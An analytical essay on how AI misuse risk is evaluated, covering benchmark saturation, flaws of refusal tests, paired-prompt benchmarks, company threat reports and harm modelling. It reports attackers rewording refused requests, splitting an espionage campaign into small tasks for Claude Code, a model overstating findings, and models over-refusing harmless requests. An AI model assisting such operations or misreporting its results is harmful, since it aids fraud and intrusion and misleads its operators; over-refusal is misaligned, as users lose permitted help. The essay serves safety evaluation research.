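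In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said public cyber benchmarks were "totally saturated" and "useless" by the end of 2025. His company sells security testing, so he has an interest in saying this, but Anthropic's results support his claim in the case of Cybench. He also said the field was "very far away" from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. For example, a capture-the-flag challenge has no security staff watching for intruders. Even the simulated company networks that outside testers used for Mythos Preview had no active defences.

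### Deciding without a clear answer

If a developer can't show that a model is below a threshold, it can treat the model as though it were above. OpenAI took this precaution in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It was the first launch that OpenAI had treated as "High" for cybersecurity. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached "Critical", the next level up. On 1 September, it announced that Astra had crossed that threshold.

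"Cannot rule out" is a much weaker claim than "Critical". It means the evidence is inconclusive, and it could be true of a model well below the threshold. Neither a precautionary designation nor a lack of proof of danger shows whether the model is actually dangerous.

Anthropic reasons similarly about CB-1, its first threshold for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then use, known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model crosses it, so it has "conservatively treated" its recent models as though they do. It protects these models with filters that check conversations in real time, limits on who may bypass those filters, and safeguards against theft of the model itself.

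When tests can't show whether a model is dangerous, treating it as dangerous is more sensible than guessing, but it weakens the incentive to find out. Anthropic says that once the protections are in place, it may go into less detail on whether a model has crossed the threshold, because the answer matters less to its overall assessment. But someone still has to decide how strong the protections should be, and that depends on how much the model could help someone misuse it.

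CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, is a harder case because Anthropic says its models have not reached it. In April 2026, the definition covered any model that could "significantly help" moderately resourced teams with expert support. Anthropic conceded that, read very literally, this already included Mythos Preview and many other models, simply because they make people more productive. It argued that this reading didn't match the risk it had in mind and said it would probably revise the wording. By September, the definition required a model to substitute for scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing such weapons.

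Changing a threshold just as models reach its literal wording looks suspicious, though Anthropic did announce the problem beforehand. The new definition is easier to argue about because it is closer to an actual obstacle, but it is also harder to meet. Experts will have to judge whether a model can replace a world-leading specialist, since a quiz is unlikely to settle that question.

The same difficulty has come up in automated AI research, though that isn't a form of misuse. Anthropic could easily rule out that a model had reached its next threshold for this capability if the model scored below certain levels on benchmarks. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had roughly reached those levels. Anthropic then relied on its general impressions of the model and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher with the tools available or coming soon.

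By November, the question was whether AI had doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. thezvi cites an estimate of 1.88 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and notes that 32 of 100 reruns of the analysis gave 2 or more. The best estimate is below the threshold of 2, but the interval includes 2, so the analysis can't rule out a doubling. According to thezvi, Anthropic declared the threshold met the day after it released Mythos 5.2, based on what it expected from future models.

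### The missing step in company reports

The 2025 critique of eval reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic was mostly about their failure to explain how the scores supported their conclusions. OpenAI, for example, said its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Of the four biology tests it reported, one was nearing saturation, and its o3 model matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI didn't explain why those results put its models on the cusp rather than over the threshold.

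Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests without comparing them with human scores. Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold of concern, but did not say which tests that conclusion depended on. It also stopped mentioning its earlier judgement that LAB-Bench was no longer valid for the purpose.

The critique also argued that the companies were underestimating their models through weak elicitation. One Google DeepMind score for AI research skills rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. The critique acknowledged that its examples were cherry-picked, because the companies hadn't published enough for a systematic check.

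One reader defended the high thresholds by arguing that existing tests required neither long-term memory nor continued learning, so models could do very well on them and still be poor at real work. This argument is reasonable and may be correct, but it doesn't answer the main complaint, which was that the companies had not made this argument or any other.

Anthropic's reports have since improved in this respect. The card for Mythos 5.1 states what scores would be notable, includes the scales experts used, and explains the decision on CB-2. The reasons given are that the model had few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, and made mistakes that only someone with considerable expertise would catch. Readers can dispute these reasons, which they could hardly do with scores alone.

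The reports still don't describe what result would have led to the opposite decision. thezvi made this complaint about CB-2 and also makes it about cyber skills, where Anthropic maintains that Mythos 5.2 can't conduct attacks entirely on its own while developing new methods. He doesn't claim to know where the line should be, but he says the tests need to get better.

Anthropic tested how well a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 could run a simulated covert influence campaign. According to the model's card, the score fell in the range associated with the company's second threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared to be saturated and the targets were simulated people. These are good reasons, but if a low score would have counted as reassurance and a high score counts as inconclusive, no score could have counted as evidence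 of danger.

### What developers have to show instead

A company that can no longer argue that its model lacks dangerous skills needs another reason to think release is safe. It can try to show that safeguards stop people who would misuse the model from getting dangerous help, or look for evidence that those people would fail at the real task even with that help. Both claims are harder to test than a model's knowledge of virology, because the first depends on how hard attackers try and the second on what people do with the answers.

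Access to the recent Claude models already follows this logic. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public in April because of its cyber skills, although its own policy didn't require this. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two November releases as the same underlying model. Organisations have to apply to use Mythos. Fable has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic says this "allows us to make it available to all users".

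Relying on safeguards makes their failure much more serious. Jailbreaking a model gains an attacker nothing if the model can't do the task, but if it can, the jailbreak may give them everything the safeguard was blocking. Theft is also a bigger worry, because a thief who copies the model can run it without the company's filters.

Safeguards also hinder legitimate users. Anthropic acknowledged in September that the cyber filters on Fable 5.1 would block some harmless requests because it had chosen a wide safety margin. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Help Net Security reports the company's claim that the new safeguards are just as robust. Testers have to check that claim by sending the model harmful requests and examining its responses, rather than by giving it a virology quiz.

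## Why refusing harmful prompts is a weak measure of safety from misuse

Refusal tests are the most direct check on a model's safeguards. Testers list kinds of harm, such as fraud, harassment and weapons, and write requests for each. They send the requests to the model one at a time, usually with no conversation beforehand, and a grader marks each response as a refusal or harmful help.

AdvBench, an early example from 2023, is best known for its list of about 500 one-sentence instructions to do something harmful. Researchers often graded responses by searching them for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry". HarmBench, from 2024, compares jailbreaks as well as models. In one setting, testers insert each request into a fixed set of jailbreak templates that people had already used on chatbots. HarmBench reports an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that get the model to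 carry out the request.

HarmBench soon became part of a standard suite. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) combined it with four other benchmarks, including XSTest, which checks for over-refusal, and tested 24 models on the suite. They wanted results outsiders could compare, because each developer was reporting its own narrow selection of tests. They cite a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which testers had used only 12 on leading models by March 2024.

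A single score can hide a model's failure to refuse an entire category of harmful requests. If a test has ten equally large categories, a model that refuses every request in nine and none in the tenth scores 90%. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) criticises HarmBench for reporting one attack success rate across very different harms. This criticism is fair only of the headline number, because HarmBench also reports a separate figure for copyright, which the paper uses.

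*Intent Laundering* (2026) found that AdvBench and HarmBench overuse openly alarming words, and that models look less safe when requests don't contain them. A high refusal rate may therefore partly reflect how a model reacts to those words.

### Between a refusal and less harm

People who treat a refusal rate as a measure of safety assume that a refusal keeps information from the person asking, that the person's attempt fails without that information, and that the failed attempt means less harm in the world.

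A grader that looks only for refusals can misjudge whether a response is harmful. It will miss a response that opens with an apology and then gives the information anyway, and it will flag one that agrees cheerfully but contains nothing useful. The person can also keep asking, and Ryan quotes Anthropic's warning that a model that handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth".

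Even if the model withholds the information, the person may find it with a web search or get it from another model. They may also have been held back by something else, such as a lack of money or practical skill. CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from a Georgetown University research centre, suggests asking whether a model provides previously unavailable information and whether access to it raises a malicious actor's chance of success. Testers can't answer either question by counting refusals.

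Finally, a failed attempt doesn't always mean less harm, because a swindler whose first scheme fails can try another. Suppose 1,000 swindlers ask a chatbot for a fraudulent letter and it refuses 900 of them. Of those 900, 200 rephrase the request and get their letter, 500 find one elsewhere, and 200 give up. If 180 of the 200 who gave up would have failed to fool anyone, the refusals prevented at most 20 frauds. These numbers are made up, but a 90% refusal rate can't show whether refusals prevented 20 frauds or 800.

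Yu and colleagues tried to get a little further along the chain by considering how often people make each kind of request:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests in that category

The refusal rates come from a benchmark called AIR 2024, and the shares come from WildChat, a collection of about a million real exchanges with chatbots. The results below are for Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024.

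| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Harmful answers per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | about 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | about 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | about 120 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | about 1,150 |

The refusal rates for the last two categories are only four points apart, but the estimated number of harmful answers differs almost tenfold. The figures here come from the full results in the paper's appendix because a summary table in the paper mixes up those two categories.

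Yu and colleagues caution that WildChat's users may not be typical and that frequency does not measure severity. A more basic problem is that the formula assumes the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses the benchmark's. If real wrongdoers word their requests differently, the figures in the last column could be far off.

Their second example estimates the cost of copyright lawsuits for a hypothetical chatbot that receives 3.65 million queries a year, 1% of which look like jailbreaks. HarmBench's 0.6% success rate for copyright requests to GPT-4 Turbo would give 219 infringing answers a year. If 0.2% of those led to a lawsuit with a typical award of $31,591, the expected cost would be about $14,000 a year. With an award near the top of the range, $2.9 million, it would be about $1.3 million.

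Only one of the five numbers in that calculation, the 0.6%, comes from a safety benchmark. The others are rough. Yu and colleagues had no figure for how many jailbreaks concern copyright, for example, so they counted all jailbreaks. They offer the result to illustrate how to reason from a score to a harm, not as a prediction, and it is useful for that. Nobody has comparable figures for how often an answer about a weapon leads to an attack.

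### The review of 210 safety benchmarks

Yu and colleagues also reviewed 210 safety benchmarks to see what such tests usually measure. They searched preprints and papers from the main conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, and kept those whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" and a term such as "safety", "bias", "privacy" or "red teaming". They then read the abstracts to remove papers that didn't fit, and classified the remaining benchmarks in batches. After the first 160 benchmarks, further batches of 10 to 15 showed no new patterns, so they stopped at 210.

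Two authors first classified the same 10 benchmarks separately and compared their answers, which helped the team clarify its rules. The authors then divided up the whole set, and a second author checked each classification.

Of the benchmarks reviewed, 170 (81%) test only risks that their makers had defined in advance, using predetermined prompts. Another 33 search for new forms of a known risk, for example by generating new jailbreaks. Only 2 look for behaviour that nobody had anticipated. In 143 benchmarks (68%), the model gets one message and gives one response.

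In 166 of the 210 benchmarks (79%), the main or only result is a proportion of yes/no outcomes, such as refused or not refused. Such a test counts a clumsy scam email and usable instructions for a weapon as one failure each. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those include a principled reason for their levels.

These percentages are less informative about misuse than they look. The review defines AI safety very broadly, so it counts tests of social bias and privacy alongside HarmBench. The share of misuse benchmarks with yes/no scoring might be well above or below 79%. The review also counts each benchmark once, however many developers use it, and the figures in *HELM Safety* suggest that most safety benchmarks went unused on leading models. Its search would have missed tests that companies describe only in their system cards.

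The stopping rule also doesn't show how common each flaw is in the field. If 50 more benchmarks reveal no new kind of flaw, that shows only that the list of flaws is probably close to complete. Some classifications must also have been debatable. For example, a test that averages the answers to six yes/no questions about each response into a percentage could reasonably go in either group. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their exact counts are "indicative trends rather than precise measurements".

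It is also debatable whether the 81% is a fault. A fixed set of fraud requests covers only dangers that its makers defined in advance, but it can still be a good test of whether a model refuses familiar kinds of fraud. The result becomes misleading when a developer presents it as evidence that the model is safe in general.

### When safety scores follow capability

Some safety scores may rise only because models are getting better at everything. *Safetywashing* (2024) examined this by comparing dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning. The correlation is close to 0 if capable and weak models do equally well on a safety benchmark, and close to 1 if the more capable models nearly always do better. A benchmark with a correlation close to 1 adds little to what a capability test would show.

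The study found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate highly with both a model's general ability and the amount of computing used to train it. A company could therefore train a larger model, get higher safety scores, and announce progress in safety without having done any work on it. The study's title refers to this kind of claim. The study proposed defining safety research by goals that can be empirically separated from general improvements in capability.

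That remedy may be too strict. A more capable model may be better at noticing that a request for a "customer letter" is really a scam, and this would be a gain in safety even though it came with greater capability. A high correlation shows only that a test can't separate safety from capability, so safety may still have improved. The finding also applies to "many" benchmarks rather than all of them, so it doesn't establish that scores on refusal tests in particular follow capability.

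Yu and colleagues still cited the study two years later as a reason to doubt that safety benchmarks measure what they are meant to measure. They also pointed out that greater capability can make a model more dangerous. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 could help with harmful projects that were far beyond GPT-2, from 2019.

A model's refusal rate can improve while the danger grows. Suppose an old model complies with 100 of 1,000 harmful requests, but all its answers are too poor to use. Its successor complies with only 10, but 5 of those answers are usable. The refusal rate has risen from 90% to 99%, even though the new model gives more usable answers.

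### When refusing is the wrong response

In a November 2026 post, Anthropic described a safety eval as a measure of whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe that harm would be. By that standard, a refusal can be a failure. The company's main example was a person in distress who asks about suicide. Ryan quotes the post as saying, "When a user is in crisis, simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure." A model that declined every such question would do well on a refusal test but leave the person without support or a way to reach human help.

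This example is persuasive, but it isn't about misuse, because the person in distress isn't trying to hurt anyone else. Nobody is worse off when a model refuses to help a swindler. The argument applies to misuse only because a model usually can't identify who is asking. A question about a software flaw may come from an attacker or from the person whose job is to fix the flaw. If the model refuses both, the defender loses help, and the attacker may still find it elsewhere.

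Anthropic recommends that models engage with legitimate biology and cybersecurity requests but withhold operational details that could help someone do harm. Business Standard gives the example of a model that won't provide instructions for a cyberattack but will explain how an organisation can protect itself against one. A grader that rewards only refusals may mark this partial answer as a failure. Developers who train a model to score well with that grader would then make it less useful without making it safer.

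Anthropic has a commercial reason to avoid unnecessary refusals, since they annoy paying customers, but it has still caused some. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that in June 2026, asking Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?" triggered a safety filter that switched the writer to a less capable model. Anthropic soon fixed this. A test that counted only refusals could easily have missed the problem, because a weaker model can still answer the question.

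### Measuring both errors with paired prompts

One way to catch both errors is to write two prompts on the same subject, one harmful and one legitimate. *Fortress*, a benchmark from Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers, uses such pairs. For example, the harmful prompt might ask for a plan to repeat a crime, and the legitimate one might ask for a historical account of it. Experienced red teamers wrote more than 1,000 harmful prompts for the benchmark, 500 of which are public. The harmful prompts cover weapons, political violence and terrorism, and criminal and financial activity.

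Each harmful prompt comes with four to seven yes/no questions, written by experts, about whether the response contains information that someone could act on. Three LLM judges answer each question, and the majority decides. The response's harm score is the percentage of questions that get a "yes", and the model's risk score is the average:

risk score = average of (yes answers / questions) × 100

For the legitimate prompts, another model simply checks whether the model under test refused:

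over-refusal score = (legitimate prompts refused / legitimate prompts) × 100

A model that refused everything would get a perfect 0 for risk and the worst possible score, 100, for over-refusal. An older ranking of models from 2024 and 2025 shows how much more we learn by also measuring over-refusal.

| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07 |
| o3 | 16.01 | 7.42 |
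| Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | 24.76 | 1.89 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.41 | 13.16 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.39 | 0.49 |

Scale AI ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 joint first because their risk scores were within the margin of error. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused about one in five legitimate prompts and o3 about one in thirteen, so most people would prefer o3. Claude 3.5 Haiku had a worse risk score than o3 and also refused more legitimate prompts, which shows that being quick to refuse doesn't guarantee strong safeguards. DeepSeek R1 hardly ever refused a legitimate prompt, but it gave most of the harmful information the judges were looking for.

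When each response is graded on its content, an apology followed by instructions no longer counts as safe. But the risk score still doesn't show whether the information was already easy to find or whether anybody could have carried out the plan. Every prompt is also a single message, so the score doesn't cover harmful requests spread over several messages.

The average score also doesn't show how a model's harmful help is spread across prompts. A model that averages 13 out of 100 on 500 prompts may have answered 65 in full and refused the rest, or given a little help on every one. The first model would be much more useful to a criminal with a complete plan in mind. The questions also count equally, so a trivial detail can raise the score as much as an essential one. For legitimate prompts, any answer that isn't a refusal passes, even if it is vague and useless. All three judges (o3, Claude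 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) were also in the ranking, so their grades need checking against human experts.

*ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) also pairs each of its 1,235 harmful tasks with a legitimate one that uses similar keywords, so a model can't easily do well on both by reacting to keywords alone. The tasks vary the language (English or Korean) separately from the setting (the United States or Korea). If a model is less safe in Korean, testers can see whether the language or the local context is responsible.

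Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, guidance for researchers who study how AI affects its users, also lists one-sided test sets among common faults. It recommends including cases at several levels of severity and reporting results separately for each. A misuse benchmark could easily do the same, so that a failure on a petty scam wouldn't count as much as a failure on a weapon.

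### What refusal tests are still good for

Refusal tests are quick and inexpensive, so developers can run the same prompts every time they retrain a model or change a filter. This makes the tests useful for catching safeguards that have stopped working. If the refusal rate falls from 97% to 88%, something has probably gone wrong with the safeguards, even if nobody knows how much real harm they prevented at the original rate.

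Testers need enough prompts to tell a real drop in refusals from chance. As a rough guide, Anthropic suggests at least 1,000 distinct prompts for simple single-message tests. With 1,000 prompts and a refusal rate around 97%, a drop of more than about 1.5 percentage points between two versions is unlikely to be chance. With 100 prompts, the drop would have to be nearly 5 points, and testers could miss a fault that affected one narrow subject.

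A bad result is also more informative than a good one. If a model gives usable help with fraud when asked bluntly, a swindler doesn't need a jailbreak, and the developer has something to fix before trying harder tests. Results for each category and language can show where to start. If a model refuses 98% of harmful requests in English but only 70% in Korean, its developer can investigate the gap without waiting for a red team.

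## From recorded misuse to a specified threat scenario

To write realistic prompts, testers need to know what people who misuse models type, and the companies that run the models are best placed to see it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish threat reports describing criminals and state-backed groups that have used their models. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, drew on reports from OpenAI and Google to describe modest early cases, in which attackers asked ordinary chat assistants technical questions, got help debugging malicious code, and looked up software vulnerabilities.

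Later in 2025, criminals relied on models for more of their work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) describes a large extortion operation that used Claude Code, the company's programming agent. It also describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay. Anthropic's much longer 2026 report of the same title covers December 2025 to August 2026.

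### What people wanted and what the model did

In one fraud case in the 2026 report, which Anthropic labels GTG-15001, a Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps. The studio wanted users in the United States to buy the in-app coins they needed to keep messaging their matches. It advertised the service as fully human, but Claude ran about three in four of the profiles. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas, at least 25,000 people who talked to them, and about 2.36 million messages. The studio paid real people to do what Claude couldn't, such as live video calls, and used other companies' models to edit profile pictures and suggest replies for those workers to send. Anthropic doesn't say how much money the users lost.

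In nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled, Claude stayed in character. Its instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and nothing in the conversations showed that the user was paying for messages and believed the match was human. These conversations have very little in common with a benchmark item that contains an explicit request for a romance scam.

In the influence cases, producing text was often the easy part. One person in rural Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to generate at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories supporting the Awami League, a party that had lost power. Other software turned the stories into videos. Anthropic found matching videos on several channels but no evidence that they reached a wider audience. In Malaysia, a company used Claude to build a platform that ran about 1,000 fake accounts on X and targeted voters by constituency. Claude refused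 some requests, but the operators reworded them and continued. Anthropic again found no sign that real communities took up the material.

People who worked for Russian state media could reach people more easily because their outlets already had audiences. Claude translated and drafted their articles and broadcast scripts, and the outlets distributed them. The pieces Anthropic could trace ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to text that aired. This suggests that an influence test should specify how the material would reach people, because a model's ability to write convincing propaganda may make little difference to someone with no audience.

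The best-known intrusion case is GTG-1002, which Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group sought intelligence from about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. The group built software that divided the operation into small technical tasks for Claude Code, which looked for weaknesses, wrote and ran attacks, tried stolen passwords, and sorted the stolen data by value. The other tools were mostly standard open-source security programs.

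People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from scouting to attack and the choice of what data to take. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

That estimate measures labour. It doesn't show that the group would have got only 10% to 20% as far without Claude. The group had people who could build the software and check the results, which they needed to do because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work. Anthropic also sees only what happens on Claude, so the estimate may leave out work the group did elsewhere.

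By 2026, much less prominent groups were working in a similar way. Criminals whom Anthropic links to the ShinyHunters extortion collective broke into companies and threatened to publish their data. In one case, they used a breach of a software provider to take data from about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. Anthropic's investigators say they can no longer judge who is behind an operation by how sophisticated it looks. Testers therefore don't always need to assume an expert attacker when a scenario involves a complicated attack.

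### What the record leaves out

A case appears in a company's threat report only if the person used that company's model, the company noticed the misuse, and its investigators chose to publish it. Anthropic says its 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. These cases are good evidence that a kind of misuse exists, but a poor basis for estimating how common it is.

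A larger sample helps only partly. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They included only accounts with enough known activity to classify using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. About 67% had used Claude to develop malware, and 6.5% had used it for lateral movement, or getting from one computer to others inside a network. Attackers may mostly want help with preparation, but Anthropic may also find malware easier to recognise than a few commands from the middle of an intrusion.

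Changes in detection can also look like changes in crime. The share of these accounts that Guru and colleagues scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They think attackers were using AI for riskier work, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

Which misuse gets recorded depends on what monitors detect, as Anthropic's October 2026 figures for one of its monitors show. After Claude answers, the monitor prompts it to assess whether the conversation involved potential harm. Business Today reports that on Claude Fable 5 this self-assessment catches 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

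The monitor's 78% is a share of the harmful conversations that the classifier found, and nobody knows how much misuse both of them miss. If the classifier finds only half of all harmful conversations, the monitor's 78% amounts to 39% of the total, plus any that it catches and the classifier missed.

False alarms also limit what investigators can study. Suppose 1,000 conversations in a million are harmful, and the monitor catches 780 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Investigators would have 10,770 flagged conversations, only about 7% of them harmful. They couldn't study all of these closely, so their choice of which to examine would filter the record again.

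Careful offenders are probably the most under-represented. Anthropic acknowledges that the monitor may miss harmful activity, especially when users try to evade its safeguards. Some people in the threat reports were careless. Iranian propagandists, for example, hid their location with VPNs, then repeatedly told Claude where they were and which institution they worked for. A scenario based only on people like this would understate the threat from someone who doesn't reveal such details.

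The absence of recorded cases is also hard to interpret. Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, none of the cases in the 2026 report involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. This may be because their safeguards worked, because access to Mythos was restricted and Fable 5 came out only in June 2026, or because some misuse went unnoticed.

### Why ability isn't enough

Even a complete record of what models can do for criminals wouldn't show how much harm to expect. Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue that cyber risk also depends on whether attackers adopt the technology and how much damage it does when they do. They expect attackers to adopt a tool if it cuts costs, lets them reach many more victims, needs little expertise, or helps them avoid defences. The damage depends on who adopts the tool, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and whether it brings in people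 who couldn't attack before.

Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, even though language models write fluent emails cheaply and ChatGPT had been available since November 2022. An industry body, the Anti-Phishing Working Group, recorded a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away domain names. If losing free domains hurt phishers that much, the work of writing emails was probably not what limited them.

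Lukošiūtė and Swanda also suggest that researchers may have tested the wrong skill. They cite Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers make their emails suspicious so that only the most gullible people reply. A test that rewards polished emails would then measure something these scammers don't want. The phishing figures don't prove this, though, because criminals may have been slow to adopt the technology. Reported attacks also don't show whether each attack became more successful.

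To show how a model's ability and the risk it poses can differ, Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote 100 requests for everyday technical help that an attacker might need. Each request had a neutral version that hid its purpose and a short version that stated the malicious intent. They tested three models on both versions and on 40 cybercrime prompts from HarmBench, and checked whether the answers to the neutral versions were correct.

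| Model | Complied: HarmBench | Complied: stated intent | Complied: neutral request | Correct: neutral request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 64% | 93% | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 13% | 68% | 99% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34% | 81% | 90% | 33% |

The HarmBench column alone would have looked reassuring, at least for the first two models. Despite the high compliance rates, Lukošiūtė and Swanda concluded that the risk was only moderate. The answers sped up familiar techniques for people with some knowledge, but they didn't make attacks much cheaper or let a complete novice carry one out.

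The test results are numbers, but the "moderate" rating is a judgement, and another expert could weigh the same factors differently. The rating was also for chat assistants of early 2025. Lukošiūtė and Swanda warned that automating more of an attack would raise the risk, and GTG-1002 automated more within the year. Their argument that risk can't be judged from a test score without information about attackers still holds for newer models.

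### The fields of a scenario

A specified scenario records that information before testing begins. The table fills in the fields for an invented case of romance fraud, in which someone pretends to be in love to get money. The division of work between people and the model comes from the dating-app case.

| Field | Romance fraud | What it decides about the test |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Three people who have run smaller scams before | Whom the tester imitates |
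| Skill and budget | Ordinary computer skills, weak English, $2,000 a month | How much effort and which tools the tester may use |
| Goal | $5,000 from each victim | What counts as success |
| Steps | Find people, build trust over several weeks, satisfy their doubts, ask for money, collect it | Which tasks the test could cover |
| Bottleneck | The hours needed to keep up many conversations in good English | Which task to test first |
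| Model's role | Writes the messages, while people handle video calls and money | What the model must do, and what it may leave to people |
| Access and safeguards | A paid account with the usual filters and bans, or a downloadable model if that fails | Which models and protections to include |
| No-model baseline | The same three people with message templates and translation software | What the result is compared with |
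| Harm and severity | Lost savings and lasting distress | How serious a failure is |

The bottleneck is the most important field and often the hardest to fill in. Recorded cases can help identify it, because criminals have little reason to pay for help with something they find easy. The dating-app studio used Claude to keep up thousands of conversations and paid people for video calls, so both were probably hard to get otherwise. A test of this scenario would have to cover a long conversation with a simulated victim, because we would learn little from testing whether a model can write one charming message.

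The access field matters because offenders switch models. In one of Anthropic's biology cases, a platform for researchers used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. If a free downloadable model writes nearly as well as the paid one, a refusal in the romance scenario may prevent very few frauds.

The baseline is the hardest field to fill in from threat reports. Anthropic's investigators try to judge how much AI added to an operation's speed, scale and depth, but they see only what the offenders did with the model and can't observe the same people working without it. Until testers run an uplift study, the baseline is an estimate, and the specification should label it as one.

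Changing a field in the scenario can change what a result means. If the three fraudsters spoke perfect English and already employed 50 typists, the model's messages might be just as good but would mainly save wages. The original three can barely hold one conversation in English, so the same messages might make the fraud possible.

### From a scenario to an amount of harm

Once the fields are filled in, testers can estimate the harm:

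harm per year = actors × attempts per actor × success rate × loss per success

All the figures in this example are invented.

| | Actors | Attempts each | Success rate | Loss | Harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a model | 1,000 | 10 | 2% | $5,000 | $1m |
| With a model | 1,500 | 10 | 3% | $5,000 | $2.25m |

The model adds $1.25 million of harm a year. A test that measured only the success rate would put the increase at $0.5 million, for a total of $1.5 million. It would miss the 500 people who took up fraud because the model made it easier.

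A benchmark usually covers only part of the success rate, because the fraudster has to get through several steps. Suppose half of the targets keep replying, a fifth of those come to trust the fraudster, and a fifth of those pay:

50% × 20% × 20% = 2%

If better messages raise the share of targets who keep replying to 75%, the success rate becomes 3%. Even if every target kept replying, it would reach only 4% if the other steps stayed the same. But better messages might well also make people more trusting or more willing to pay, so testers shouldn't assume that the steps are independent.

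Test logs can also help estimate the number of attempts, because they show how much time and money the model saves on each one. Testing the model alone cannot supply the number of actors, which depends on adoption, or the loss, which depends on the victims, their savings, and whether a bank stops the payment.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of calculation to nine cyberattack scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. The project came from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, and a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), sets out the full method. The team defined each scenario by its actor, target and type of attack, then estimated the four terms for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. They broke the success rate into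 steps from ATT&CK and assumed that an attack fails if any required step fails.

Nine cybersecurity experts then estimated, for one scenario, how each term would change if a model could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. They did this in a Delphi study, in which they gave estimates, discussed their disagreements, and estimated again. The team also used language models to simulate experts and produce estimates for all the scenarios. It combined the results with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a value for each term from the range the experts considered plausible and calculates the harm. This gives a spread of possible harms instead of a single figure.

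In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated harm was higher with the AI of the time than without it. None of the four terms explained most of the increase across scenarios. If that is right, a test that measures only success rates will often miss much of the added risk. But Murray and colleagues included only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so seven out of nine is not an estimate of how often AI helps attackers in general.

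The expert estimates are the weakest part. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and they disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder. The simulated experts gave probabilities similar to the human experts' but often lower quantities, and they were more certain, especially about highly capable AI. The simulated experts' agreement with one another is poor evidence of accuracy, since language models may share the same mistakes. One human expert checked the simulated estimates for implausible values.

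Another problem is that Murray and colleagues used Cybench and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities, for every term that AI might change. They acknowledge that they had no benchmark for social engineering (manipulating people), even though it is central to their phishing scenario. An expert therefore had to guess how a model's skill at breaking into software would affect its skill at deceiving an office worker.

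Cybench has also saturated since then, so the models of harm that use it can no longer distinguish between the strongest AI models. This leaves only the estimate for the hardest tasks, on which the experts disagreed most.

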